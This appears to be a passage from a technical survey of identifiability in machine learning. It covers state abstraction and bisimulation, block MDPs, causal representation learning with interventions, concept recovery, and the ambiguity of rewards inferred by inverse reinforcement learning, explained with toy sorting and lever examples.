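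A new situation can require an agent to make more distinctions. Suppose someone announces a bonus of 2 for every object picked. A blue round object is now worth 1 and a blue square is worth −3. An agent that stores all four payoffs and understands the announcement will start picking blue round objects, while one that stores only colour will treat all blue objects alike. Their behaviour before the announcement did not reveal this difference.

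Knowing how the agent chooses its actions can also raise the minimum. Suppose it faces two doors. The left door leads to a room with a box that gives a reward of 10. The right door gives a reward of 2 immediately and leads to a room with a box that gives a reward of 1. In both rooms, the best action is to open the box. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right door is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

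An abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge the two rooms. A planner using it would then treat both doors as leading to the same place and take the right door for the extra 2. Walsh and colleagues state more generally that planning with any of the first four types of abstraction gives a policy that is optimal in the real task, but planning with the last type may not. So if an agent takes the left door, and we know it plans using its own representation, that representation must separate the rooms even though the agent does the same thing in both. An agent that copied its policy from an expert doesn't have to separate them.

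### Bisimulation

The first condition in the table is known as bisimulation. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the standard definition. Divide the states into groups. The division is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy both of these equations, for every action a and every group G:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

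Here R is the expected reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state is in G. To find the coarsest such division in a finite task, we group states with the same rewards and then split any group whose members lead to different groups, as with the lamp.

Bisimulation is much stricter than equality of actions. No two of the four objects with different payoffs are bisimilar, although the best agent treats both red objects alike and both blue objects alike. Bisimulation is also stricter than equality of values. Suppose every action in one state leads to a prize of 1, and every action in another leads to a prize of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Every policy has the same expected reward from both states, but the states are not bisimilar because they lead to different prizes.

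Zhang and colleagues treat bisimulation as the same as preserving the model, while *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) argues that bisimulation allows coarser abstractions. The two conditions are identical under the definitions given here, so the 2025 result must depend on a different definition of one of them. The 2025 paper also gives the first bounds on how much reward an agent loses by using an approximate bisimulation, and finds that the loss depends on how the agent converts its abstract policy back into actions in the original task.

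Exact bisimulation separates two states even if their rewards differ by a tiny amount, so researchers often use a distance instead. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, use one due to Norm Ferns and colleagues:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ ( |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γW(s₁, s₂, a) )

W is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The optimal values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ), but a large distance doesn't imply a large difference in value. In the payoff example, the next object doesn't depend on the present one, so W is zero and the distance between the two blue objects is 4, the difference between their payoffs of −1 and −5. Their optimal values are still equal, because the best agent leaves both.

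Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turned these ideas into a way of training neural networks. The network learns an internal description of each state and uses it to predict the reward and the next state's description. If both predictions have zero error for every state and action, the network never gives the same description to two states with different values, at least for policies whose values change smoothly across descriptions. The guarantee limits which states the network may merge but doesn't require it to merge any, since a network that kept every detail of the state could also have zero error. In practice, the errors can be measured only on the available data, which provide little information about states the agent never visits.

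### When each observation comes from one hidden state

A dishwashing robot can receive many different camera images of the same arrangement of dishes. In 2019, Simon Du and colleagues introduced the block Markov decision process to describe tasks like this. The world moves between a finite set of hidden states s, and each hidden state produces observations x with probability q(x | s). No two hidden states can produce the same observation, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state. A learner that knows which block each image belongs to can therefore identify the hidden state from a single image.

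The learner has to discover the blocks by acting, and existing algorithms can do this only under certain assumptions. The set of decoders they search must include one that assigns observations to the right blocks. They also have to reach every relevant hidden state often enough, which is hard because they need a good decoder to explore efficiently but have to explore to learn one. Even then, the learner recovers the states only up to renaming, because their labels never appear in the data.

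The data may not determine the number of hidden states either. A kitchen with blue wallpaper and the same kitchen with green wallpaper could be two hidden states, or one state with two appearances. An algorithm by Dipendra Misra and colleagues merges observations if the agent reaches them in the same way and they lead to the same places. It would count the two kitchens as one state if the wallpaper affected neither how the agent got there nor where it could go next.

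These guarantees work best when there are few hidden states. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) asked whether a task that is easy to learn when the states are visible stays easy when the learner has to decode them. It does for small finite sets of states, but not for most of the richer settings that theorists study, where learning can require far too much data even if the learner already knows exactly how the hidden states behave. The learner still has to work out which hidden state an image came from, and this can be very hard when the rules governing those states involve chance. One remedy they analyse is to reveal the hidden states during training but not afterwards.

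In many tasks, a single observation doesn't identify the state, so Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) group whole histories in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*. Two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. This is the coarsest grouping that loses no information about the future, and it is unique up to renaming when the number of groups is finite. If the learner's world is the lamp machine, the causal states are the three states of the smallest machine, so the learner, like Moore's experimenter, cannot discover the lamp's fourth state.

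An observer who then watches the learner has a harder problem, because the learner's actions may not reveal every distinction it makes. Suppose the dishwashing robot has correctly recovered every hidden state, including which cupboard each clean plate is in. If it only ever washes dirty plates, its actions may look the same as those of a robot that ignores the cupboards.

### Variables the agent cannot affect

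Suppose the state consists of the dishes x and the wallpaper w. The wallpaper changes on its own, and affects neither the reward nor the dishes:

P(x′, w′ | x, w, a) = P(x′ | x, a) P(w′ | w)

R(x, w, a) = R(x, a)

An agent can then act optimally using x alone. It may also store w and ignore it, and its actions would not reveal this under any combination of dishes and wallpaper. The coarsest bisimulation drops the wallpaper, while a network trained to reconstruct the camera image has to keep it. Agents using these two representations could act differently later if given a new task that involved the wallpaper.

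A variable that the agent cannot affect may still matter. In the sorting task, the agent cannot influence the colour of the next object, but its reward depends on colour. Whether a learner keeps colour in its representation therefore depends on what it is learning to do.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study agents that receive no reward. These agents maximise empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of behaviour can influence the state it reaches later. The empowerment of a starting state s₀ is max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀), where Z is the behaviour, S⁺ is the later state and I is the information that each gives about the other. The maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent chooses its behaviours.

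This produces two representations, one of the starting state and one of the state reached. The first ignores the colour of a maze's walls if the colour doesn't change where the agent can go. It also gives two states the same description if they differ only in which button performs which action. The second groups states by how the agent gets to them. If a door is locked half the time at random, the second gives "next to the locked door" and "next to the open door" the same description, but the first distinguishes them.

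In the sorting task, no action affects which object comes next, so the theorem on starting states implies that all four kinds of object get the same description. The learner would drop colour, the one feature that a reward for red objects depends on. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that learning from reward may instead drop features that a later task needs.

Their result depends on the representations being minimal, meaning that two states get different descriptions only if the difference helps to identify the agent's behaviour. They argue that existing training methods tend to satisfy this without being forced to. But an observer cannot check it from behaviour, because a network that also stored the wall colour could choose exactly the same actions.

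The features a representation keeps can also depend on how the data was collected. Some earlier methods learn a representation by predicting which action led from one state to another. According to Bastankhah and colleagues, these methods are guaranteed to drop uncontrollable features only if the policy that collected the data did not depend on them. If a robot happened to turn left whenever the wallpaper was green, the wallpaper would help to predict its actions, so the network might keep it. Maximising empowerment avoids this problem because the best policies for that objective need not depend on such features.

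### Comparing environments

A variable may also predict reward less well in one place than in another. Suppose objects come from two factories, and colour correctly predicts whether an object is valuable 80 percent of the time in both. Shape does so 90 percent of the time in the first factory and 60 percent in the second. A learner trained only in the first factory would do better there by using shape instead of colour, but would do worse in the second if it kept using shape. A learner with data from both factories could find that only the relation between colour and value stays the same.

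Jonas Peters and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 as invariant causal prediction, and in 2020 Zhang and colleagues applied it to block Markov decision processes. Zhang's group considered families of environments that share hidden states, dynamics and rewards but look different, where each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. They proved that an abstraction preserves the model in every environment in the family if it keeps the variables that determine the reward and all the variables that influence them over time. In CartPole, a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities, so the abstraction must keep those too.

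The theorem establishes which variables are sufficient, but the learner still has to find them. A single training environment may not provide enough information, and the learner can identify the right variables from several environments only if the interventions are varied enough. If every red object is round and every blue one square in both factories, colour and shape predict value equally well in each, so the learner cannot separate them by comparing the factories. The guarantees for finding the variables also apply mainly to linear models. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues relied on experiments, in which their method generalised better to new environments than the alternatives they tested.

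An observer can use the same idea to study an agent, by changing the wallpaper or the factory and recording whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the agent's representation must include something about what changed. If they stay the same, the agent may have dropped that variable or stored it without using it.

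## Latent causes: when the variables behind observations can be recovered

A learner that compares two factories can find out whether colour or shape predicts value more reliably, but only if it already treats colour and shape as separate variables. A camera gives the learner only pixels. Causal representation learning is the task of recovering the hidden variables behind such data and the causal relations between them.

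In the usual setup, the world contains hidden variables V₁ to Vₙ. Each depends on its direct causes, if any, and on a noise term Uᵢ that is independent of the other noise terms. Arrows from each direct cause to its effect form a graph, which must contain no loops. The learner observes only X = f(V), where the mixing function f turns the hidden variables into, for example, a photograph. The learner has to work out the variables and the graph without knowing f.

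### Redness, roundness and a rotation

Suppose the objects in the sorting task now vary continuously. Let A be an object's redness and B its roundness, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that A and B are independent and that each follows the standard Gaussian curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate this pair of variables by 45 degrees:

P = (A − B)/√2

Q = (A + B)/√2

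P is high for objects that are redder than they are round, and Q is high for objects that are both. The joint density of A and B at the point (a, b) is

(1/2π) exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

The rotation keeps every point at the same distance from the centre, since p² + q² = (a² − 2ab + b²)/2 + (a² + 2ab + b²)/2 = a² + b². It also preserves area. The joint density of P and Q is therefore (1/2π) exp(−(p² + q²)/2), so P and Q are also independent standard Gaussians. Because A = (P + Q)/√2 and B = (Q − P)/√2, anything that depends on A and B can be written in terms of P and Q instead. Even with unlimited photographs, a learner has no reason to prefer redness and roundness to P and Q.

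The two descriptions stop being equivalent when someone changes the objects. Suppose a painter gives every object a redness of 2 without changing its shape.

| Variable | Before painting | After painting |
|---|---|---|
| Redness, A | mean 0, variance 1 | always 2 |
| Roundness, B | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| P | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1.41, variance 0.5 |
| Q | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1.41, variance 0.5 |

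Only one variable changed in the first description, but both changed in the second, and they are no longer independent because P + Q is now always 2.83. Someone who took P and Q for the separate causes would expect to be able to set P to 2 without changing Q. That would produce objects with an average redness of 1.41 and an average roundness of −1.41, unlike the ones the painter produced.

### Why independence is not enough

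If the mixing function is linear, this failure occurs only with Gaussian variables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-Gaussian variables make the linear problem identifiable. Suppose A and B are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their possible values fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. P then reaches its largest value, √2, only when A is 1 and B is −1, which forces Q to be 0. Knowing P now gives information about Q, so a learner looking for independent variables would reject P and Q. The method of searching for independent variables is called independent component analysis (ICA).

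Photographs are not linear functions of redness and roundness, and when the mixing is nonlinear, independence is again not enough to identify the variables. We can stretch the scale of each evenly spread variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then squeeze the results until they are evenly spread again. The new variables are independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, but each now depends on both redness and roundness. The same method works for any independent variables with continuous distributions.

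Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; fuller version 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their argument applies even when the observed variables are dependent. For example, in data on people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so it is independent of height, and height qualifies as one of the hidden components. Starting from weight instead would make weight a component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, since independence alone would let us count any observed variable as a hidden cause.

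In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied the result to the neural networks of the time. Researchers were training these networks on unlabelled images, hoping that each internal variable would match one real property, such as an object's colour. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general for two or more independent variables. For any representation that separates the true variables, there is another that fits the images equally well but in which changing one true variable changes every internal variable. Their experiments also showed no apparent way to identify the well-separated networks without some labels.

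The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that a learner can use. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point, but adds that the learner then needs a built-in preference for certain solutions and that the data must suit that preference. The learner is then like the observer in the sorting task who favours "red" because it is simple.

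Suppose the learner sees an auxiliary variable along with the observations, such as the time of day or the factory an object came from, and the hidden variables are independent given its value. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* proves that the learner can then recover each hidden variable up to an invertible transformation, if the auxiliary variable affects the hidden variables' distributions strongly enough and in enough different ways.

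### How interventions separate the variables

Interventions provide a more direct kind of extra data. Suppose someone adds pigment at the factory, which raises average redness from 0 to 1 and leaves roundness alone. The density of objects with redness a and roundness b changes by the factor

exp(−(a − 1)²/2) / exp(−a²/2) = exp(a − ½)

Roundness cancels because its distribution is the same before and after. The mixing function also cancels, because it turns both densities into densities of photographs in the same way. The learner can therefore estimate this factor from photographs alone. Photographs of objects with redness 2 become about 4.5 times as common, and photographs of objects with redness −1 become about 0.22 times as common. By sorting the photographs by this factor, the learner sorts them by redness, even though it started with no concept of redness.

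In the rotated description, the same factor is exp((p + q)/√2 − ½). It depends on both variables, so changing P or Q alone could not have produced it. If the learner knows that someone changed only one variable, it can rule out P and Q. A second intervention, on roundness, reveals B in the same way.

Causal relations between the hidden variables make the task harder. Suppose the redder clay is easier to shape, so that redness V₁ affects roundness V₂, with V₂ = V₁ + U₂. A learner could treat V₁ and the noise U₂ as the hidden variables, with no arrow between them, and still fit all the undisturbed photographs. To exclude such solutions, suppose the learner has a candidate pair of variables Z₁ and Z₂, one dataset where someone has changed the redness, and another where someone has set roundness at random, ignoring redness. The argument has three steps:

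1. The change in redness alters the frequency of photographs by a factor that depends only on V₁. In the candidate description, it depends only on Z₁. So V₁ must be a function of Z₁ alone.
2. In the dataset with random roundness, V₂ is independent of V₁ and Z₂ is independent of Z₁. For each value of Z₁, the translation from Z₂ to V₂ has to turn the same starting distribution into the same final one. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do that, and a smooth translation can't jump between them as Z₁ changes. So V₂ must be a function of Z₂ alone.
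3. If the candidate had no arrow between Z₁ and Z₂, they would be independent in the undisturbed data. V₁ and V₂ would then be independent too, which they are not.

The second step needs a perfect intervention, one that removes all influence from the variable's usual causes. If the experimenter had only changed the noise U₂, for example by using less steady machinery, the description with V₁ and U₂ as separate causes would also have fitted this dataset, because only U₂ would have changed. Setting roundness at random rules that description out, because U₂ = V₂ − V₁ then depends on redness.

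### The theorem for two variables

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, turned this argument into a theorem that assumes no particular form for the mixing function or the causal mechanisms. It has these conditions:

1. There are two hidden variables, and the learner knows this.
2. The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and it is the same in every dataset.
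3. All the datasets come from one causal model, and each intervention changes the mechanism of a single variable.
4. The hidden variables have only the independences that their graph implies. This is called faithfulness.
5. The learner has one dataset that it knows to be undisturbed, and one with a perfect intervention on each variable. It need not know which intervention is which.
6. All the densities are smooth, and they are positive for every combination of values.
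7. For each variable, the ratio of its new density to its old one (given its causes) always has a non-zero slope as the variable changes.
8. The mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other. Let r be the ratio of the new density of V₂ to its old density given V₁. For some continuous function φ, the average of φ(r) must differ between the undisturbed data and the data where someone has intervened on V₁.

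If a candidate solution satisfies the same assumptions about the mixing function and the causal model, and fits all three datasets, it matches the truth up to the order of the variables and an invertible transformation of each one.

The pigment satisfies condition 7 for redness because the ratio of new to old frequency rises steadily with redness. An intervention that only widened the spread of redness would not satisfy it, because the ratio would be the same at redness 1 and redness −1. Condition 8 excludes candidates that match the interventions to the wrong variables, such as one in which the pigment changed Z₂. The average of r is always 1 in both datasets, so the required difference must be in another quantity, such as the average of r². Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that mechanisms chosen at random would almost always satisfy condition 8.

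Condition 6 matters most for the puzzle about red and round. It requires every combination of redness and roundness to occur with some probability, so it excludes a world that contains only red round objects and blue square ones. The theorem shows how to find variables that are mixed together in the photographs, but it doesn't cover variables that never vary separately.

The learner may still list roundness before redness if neither affects the other, or report the cube of redness instead of redness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that more data from interventions cannot determine which description is right, because for every intervention in one description, an equivalent description has an intervention on the same number of variables that produces the same photographs. The strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the joint distribution would change if that influence were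 removed, is the same in all of these descriptions.

They also tested the theorem on 50 simulated systems with two variables, using a neural network as the mixing function. They fitted one model with the correct graph and interventions, and others with the wrong graph or with the interventions swapped. The correct model usually predicted new data best and was the only one to recover the hidden variables reliably.

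### More variables, and simpler models

Other theorems cover different combinations of assumptions. In each row of the table, the data are enough to identify both the variables and the graph if further conditions like those above hold.

| Mixing function | Causal model | Data that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear with Gaussian noise | Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable |
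| Any smooth, invertible function | Linear with Gaussian noise | The same |
| Any smooth, invertible function | Any, with two variables | The same |
| Any smooth, invertible function | Any, with any number of variables | Two different perfect interventions per variable, with known pairs |
| Any smooth, invertible function | Any, with any number of variables | Undisturbed data and two different perfect interventions per variable, with unknown pairs |

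Chandler Squires and colleagues proved the linear result in 2023, which leaves only the order and scale of the variables undetermined. They also showed that one imperfect intervention per variable is not enough in the linear case. Imperfect interventions are generally not enough in nonlinear models either, because they include changes to the noise alone, but extra assumptions can make them sufficient. For example, *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) lists a result in which imperfect interventions suffice when the causal model is nonlinear and the mixing function is a polynomial.

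The fourth row is another theorem from von Kügelgen's group. "Known pairs" means that the learner knows which two datasets involve the same variable, but not which variable it is, as could happen if an experimenter ran the same procedure at two settings. Varıcı and colleagues removed the need to know the pairs by adding undisturbed data, which also let them drop the faithfulness condition. Their algorithm was the first proven to recover the variables in this general setting. Von Kügelgen's group conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough for any number of variables, but they could not extend their proof because the number of ways to mismatch interventions and variables grows too fast.

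### Recovering concepts that people use

A photograph may depend on a thousand hidden variables, of which people care about only a few. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only those few. They define a concept as a direction in the space of hidden variables, so an object's redness, for example, is a weighted sum of its hidden variables. They chose this definition because many experiments have found that trained networks encode concepts roughly this way.

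The data come from filtering instead of intervention. Someone starts with a large collection of photographs, measures the redness of each object with some Gaussian error, and keeps those with a particular reading. If red objects tend to be round, selecting a high reading also makes the objects rounder on average. But equally red objects are equally likely to be kept, whatever their shape. The frequency of each photograph therefore changes by a factor that depends only on redness, as with the pigment, and the proof uses this fact.

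Rajendran and colleagues proved that the learner can recover each concept's value for every photograph, up to order, scale and a constant shift. The mixing function can be any differentiable function that never maps two different hidden states to the same photograph. The concepts must be linearly independent, and the filtered datasets must be varied enough. In particular, for any two concepts, some dataset must select for the first and not the second. With n concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, including the unfiltered one. Five concepts would need about seven datasets, whereas recovering all thousand hidden variables would take about a thousand. In simulations with two to four concepts, the correlation between recovered and true values averaged 0.86 to 0.98.

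The learner recovers whatever the filter selected for, which may not be what the filter's designer intended. If someone means to filter for red objects but keeps only shiny red ones, the theorem guarantees that the learner recovers the combined concept "shiny and red".

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the assumption that concepts are directions and compare labelled classes. In their example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies that live in the ocean, and turtles live in the ocean and have shells. Comparing the two classes separates the pair "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell". To separate "predator" from "sleek body", the learner needs classes that have one without the other.

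Zheng and colleagues' full result recovers each concept that varies between classes, up to order and an invertible change. For each of these concepts, there must be a set of classes in which exactly one class has the concept and the others together have every other concept. Dog breeds that differ only in overlapping features would fail this condition. The theorem also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class, and that the fitted model uses no more links between classes and concepts than actually exist. Such independence seems doubtful for many natural categories. Wings and feathers, an example from the paper, probably both vary with the size of the bird.

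The method recovered the concepts more accurately in simulations that met the conditions than in simulations that did not. With photographs of clothes, it produced variables that seem to control a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true hidden variables of those photographs, and because the paper highlights the variables that varied the most.

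### A correct model that mispredicts an action

Even a learner that has recovered the right variables and graph may be wrong about what a new action will do. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give an example with two variables, where A affects B and both have a variance of 1 throughout.

| Action | Mean of A | Mean of B | Correlation |
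|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First action | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second action | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third action, not in the learner's data | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner sees linear mixtures of A and B without any action, under the first action, and under the second. The first action is a perfect intervention on A and the second is a perfect intervention on B, so the linear theorem applies and the model can be identified up to the order and scale of its variables. The third action gives A the same distribution as the first. Anyone who therefore treats it as the same intervention on A will predict that B has a mean of 0.5 under the third action, but B's mean is 1.

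A defender of the model could correctly reply that the third action must have changed B's mechanism too, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that this reply is dangerous as a general policy. If an action counts as an intervention on A only when the outcome matches the model's prediction, then every model that fits the undisturbed data, including one with the arrow reversed, will pass every test. Somebody has to decide what an action does to the variables before seeing the result. The identifiability theorems don't settle this, because their assumptions concern the datasets the learner already has, not everything that someone might do later.

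Sometimes setting a variable has no single correct effect. In another of their examples, a heart disease score equals twice a person's LDL cholesterol minus their HDL cholesterol, plus noise. A model of total cholesterol fitted to undisturbed data predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. But adding 1 to LDL raises the score by 2, while adding 1 to HDL lowers it by 1, and both raise the total by 1. Total cholesterol describes a blood sample well, but the effect of changing it depends on how much of the change is in LDL and how much is in HDL.

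### When the hidden variables are an agent's features

In these theorems, an agent can be either the learner or the system that someone else is trying to understand. If the agent is the learner, a proof that the data identify a variable such as redness is not evidence that the agent has learned it. The theorems establish that every model of the right kind that fits all the datasets contains the true variables. But a network trained to pick valuable objects needs only a policy that earns reward, not a model that fits all the datasets, and it may earn just as much with a variable that mixes redness and roundness.

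When an observer studies the agent, the agent's features take the place of the hidden variables and its actions take the place of the photographs. The mixing function then usually has no inverse, because a single choice to pick or leave an object cannot determine both redness and roundness, whereas a photograph can contain enough detail to do so. Recording more of the agent's behaviour, as the experimenters did with the pigeons' pecks, helps but doesn't guarantee an inverse.

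The observer also needs to vary the agent's features separately, and varying the properties of objects may not do this. Of the two agents that pick red objects, one has a colour detector and a shape detector, and the other has a mismatch detector and a shape detector. If an experimenter swaps a red square for a red round object, only the shape detector changes in the first agent, but both detectors change in the second. Each agent picks both objects, so the experimenter can't tell from the actions whether the swap changed one feature or two. To change one detector at a time, the experimenter would have to intervene inside the agent. In an artificial network this means setting individual activations, which Jørgensen and colleagues regard as an unusual case where it is clear what counts as an intervention.

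## Rewards: which goals fit the same policy

An observer who cannot intervene inside an agent can still try to work out what it wants by inferring a reward function from its actions. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning, and its usual purpose is to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. A policy describes behaviour in one environment, and the agent may abandon it when the environment changes, but its reward function may stay the same. Economists need rewards for the same reason. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adjust their decision rules when regulations change, so a model of their past decisions can mislead anyone planning a new regulation.

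The theorems rest on the generous assumption that only the agent's reward is unknown to the observer. The observer knows every state, the probability of each next state, the discount factor, and the rule by which the agent turns its reward into actions. The observer also knows the agent's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data.

### When the agent always takes the best action

Suppose an agent moves between a red room and a blue room by pulling one of two levers. From either room, the left lever leads to the red room and the right lever to the blue one. The agent always pulls the left lever. It may want to be in the red room, or it may like pulling the left lever. It may also have no preferences, because if every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else also fits any policy. Stuart Russell noticed in 1998 that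 different rewards can fit the same policy, and he and Andrew Ng analysed the problem in 2000.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit an optimal policy when the reward depends only on the state. These rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, each requiring the observed action to be worth at least as much as some alternative. For the two rooms, the inequalities require only that the red room's reward be at least as high as the blue room's. The difference could be 0, 0.001 or 1,000. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell suggested favouring those that make the observed actions worth much more than the alternatives, with a penalty for large rewards. This is a reasonable heuristic, but the agent's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

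### When the agent randomises in a known way

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on how much they cost. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. In each state, the bonus is a known number λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when all actions are equally probable. Let f(s, a) be the reward and V(s) the largest total the agent can expect from state s, including bonuses. The value of taking action a first is

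Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sum is over next states s′. The agent's best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) + V(s)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues proved that V could be any function v from states to numbers. If the observed policy gives every action some probability, putting v in place of V produces a reward that makes the policy optimal and has v as its value function. To prove this, they put the reward back into the agent's problem and looked at the gap between the agent's true value function and v. The largest gap is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, both are zero.

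Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state.

Suppose the agent pulls the left lever 80 percent of the time in both rooms, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The table shows the rewards for two choices of v.

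| Room | Lever | Probability | Reward if v is 0 in both rooms | Reward if v is 2.77 in red and 0 in blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | left | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.16 |
| Red | right | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.16 |
| Blue | left | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Blue | right | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

For example, the first entry in the last column is −0.22 − 0.5 × 2.77 + 2.77 = 1.16. The first reward depends only on the lever and the second only on the room, but both produce the same policy. If someone rewires the levers so that the left one leads to the blue room, an agent with the lever reward will still pull left 80 percent of the time, while one with the room reward will pull right 80 percent of the time.

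A constant reward no longer fits, because this kind of agent would then pull each lever half the time. Adding the same constant to every reward still doesn't change the policy, which accounts for one of the two free numbers. The other is the difference between v in the red room and v in the blue room, which determines how much the agent cares about rooms relative to levers. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly set v to a constant, and so assume that the agent ignores the future.

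Econometricians reached a similar result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on people who make a series of choices.

### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless if all the hypotheses that fit the data give the same answer to the observer's question. To apply this test to rewards, they catalogued what different kinds of data cannot determine about a reward. Their rewards R(s, a, s′) may also depend on the next state, unlike those of Cao and colleagues. Two ways of changing a reward account for much of the ambiguity.

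The first is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ from states to numbers, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of states, the added terms cancel in pairs. The agent receives γΦ(s₁) on the first step and loses the same amount, after discounting, on the second. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it because it depends only on the starting state. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

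The other is redistribution over successor states. If an action can lead to several next states, we can raise the reward for reaching some of them and lower it for others, as long as the average stays the same. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value, because they don't contribute to the average.

| What the observer knows exactly | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
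| The value of every action in every state | Redistribution |
| The policy of an agent that randomises in a known way | Redistribution and shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noise-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions, the overall scale and sometimes more |

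The last two rows concern a person who looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. In Skalse and colleagues' model of noisy comparisons, the person errs more often when the two total rewards are close. With the noise set at a standard level, the person picks the better example 73 percent of the time when its total is higher by 1, and 95 percent of the time when it is higher by 3. The error rate therefore indicates the size of the difference, whereas the choices of a person who never errs reveal only the order. Inferring the size this way requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form, and each comparison to be seen often enough to estimate its error rate.

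Almost all of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. Noise-free comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only the order of outcomes. For example, someone who knows only that gold is better than silver and silver is better than bronze cannot tell whether a guaranteed silver is better than an equal chance of gold or bronze.

### Why a learned reward may not transfer

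The same ambiguity can be very harmful if the dynamics change. Suppose the simulator also has a third lever, which leads to either room with equal probability, and the true reward for pulling it is always 1. A reward of 1 + k for landing in the blue room and 1 − k for landing in the red one fits just as well, whatever k is. In the real machine, the third lever leads to the red room 60 percent of the time. The true average reward is still 1, but the learned average is

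0.6(1 − k) + 0.4(1 + k) = 1 − 0.2k

With k = 101, this is −19.2, and other values of k give any number we like.

Skalse and colleagues proved the general version. For any choice of target numbers for each state and action, some reward fits the training data as well as the true one but has those numbers as its averages in the new environment, wherever the dynamics differ. The theorem applies to any data that redistribution leaves unchanged, including both optimal and noisy policies. It doesn't predict that a learning algorithm will choose such a reward. An algorithm biased towards small numbers would avoid k = 101, but its success would depend on that bias rather than on the data.

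*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the result. If rewards that differ by redistribution cannot be told apart from the data, a reward inferred from that data may give the wrong optimal policies whenever the dynamics change. The same can happen when the discount factor changes, if the data leave shaping undetermined.

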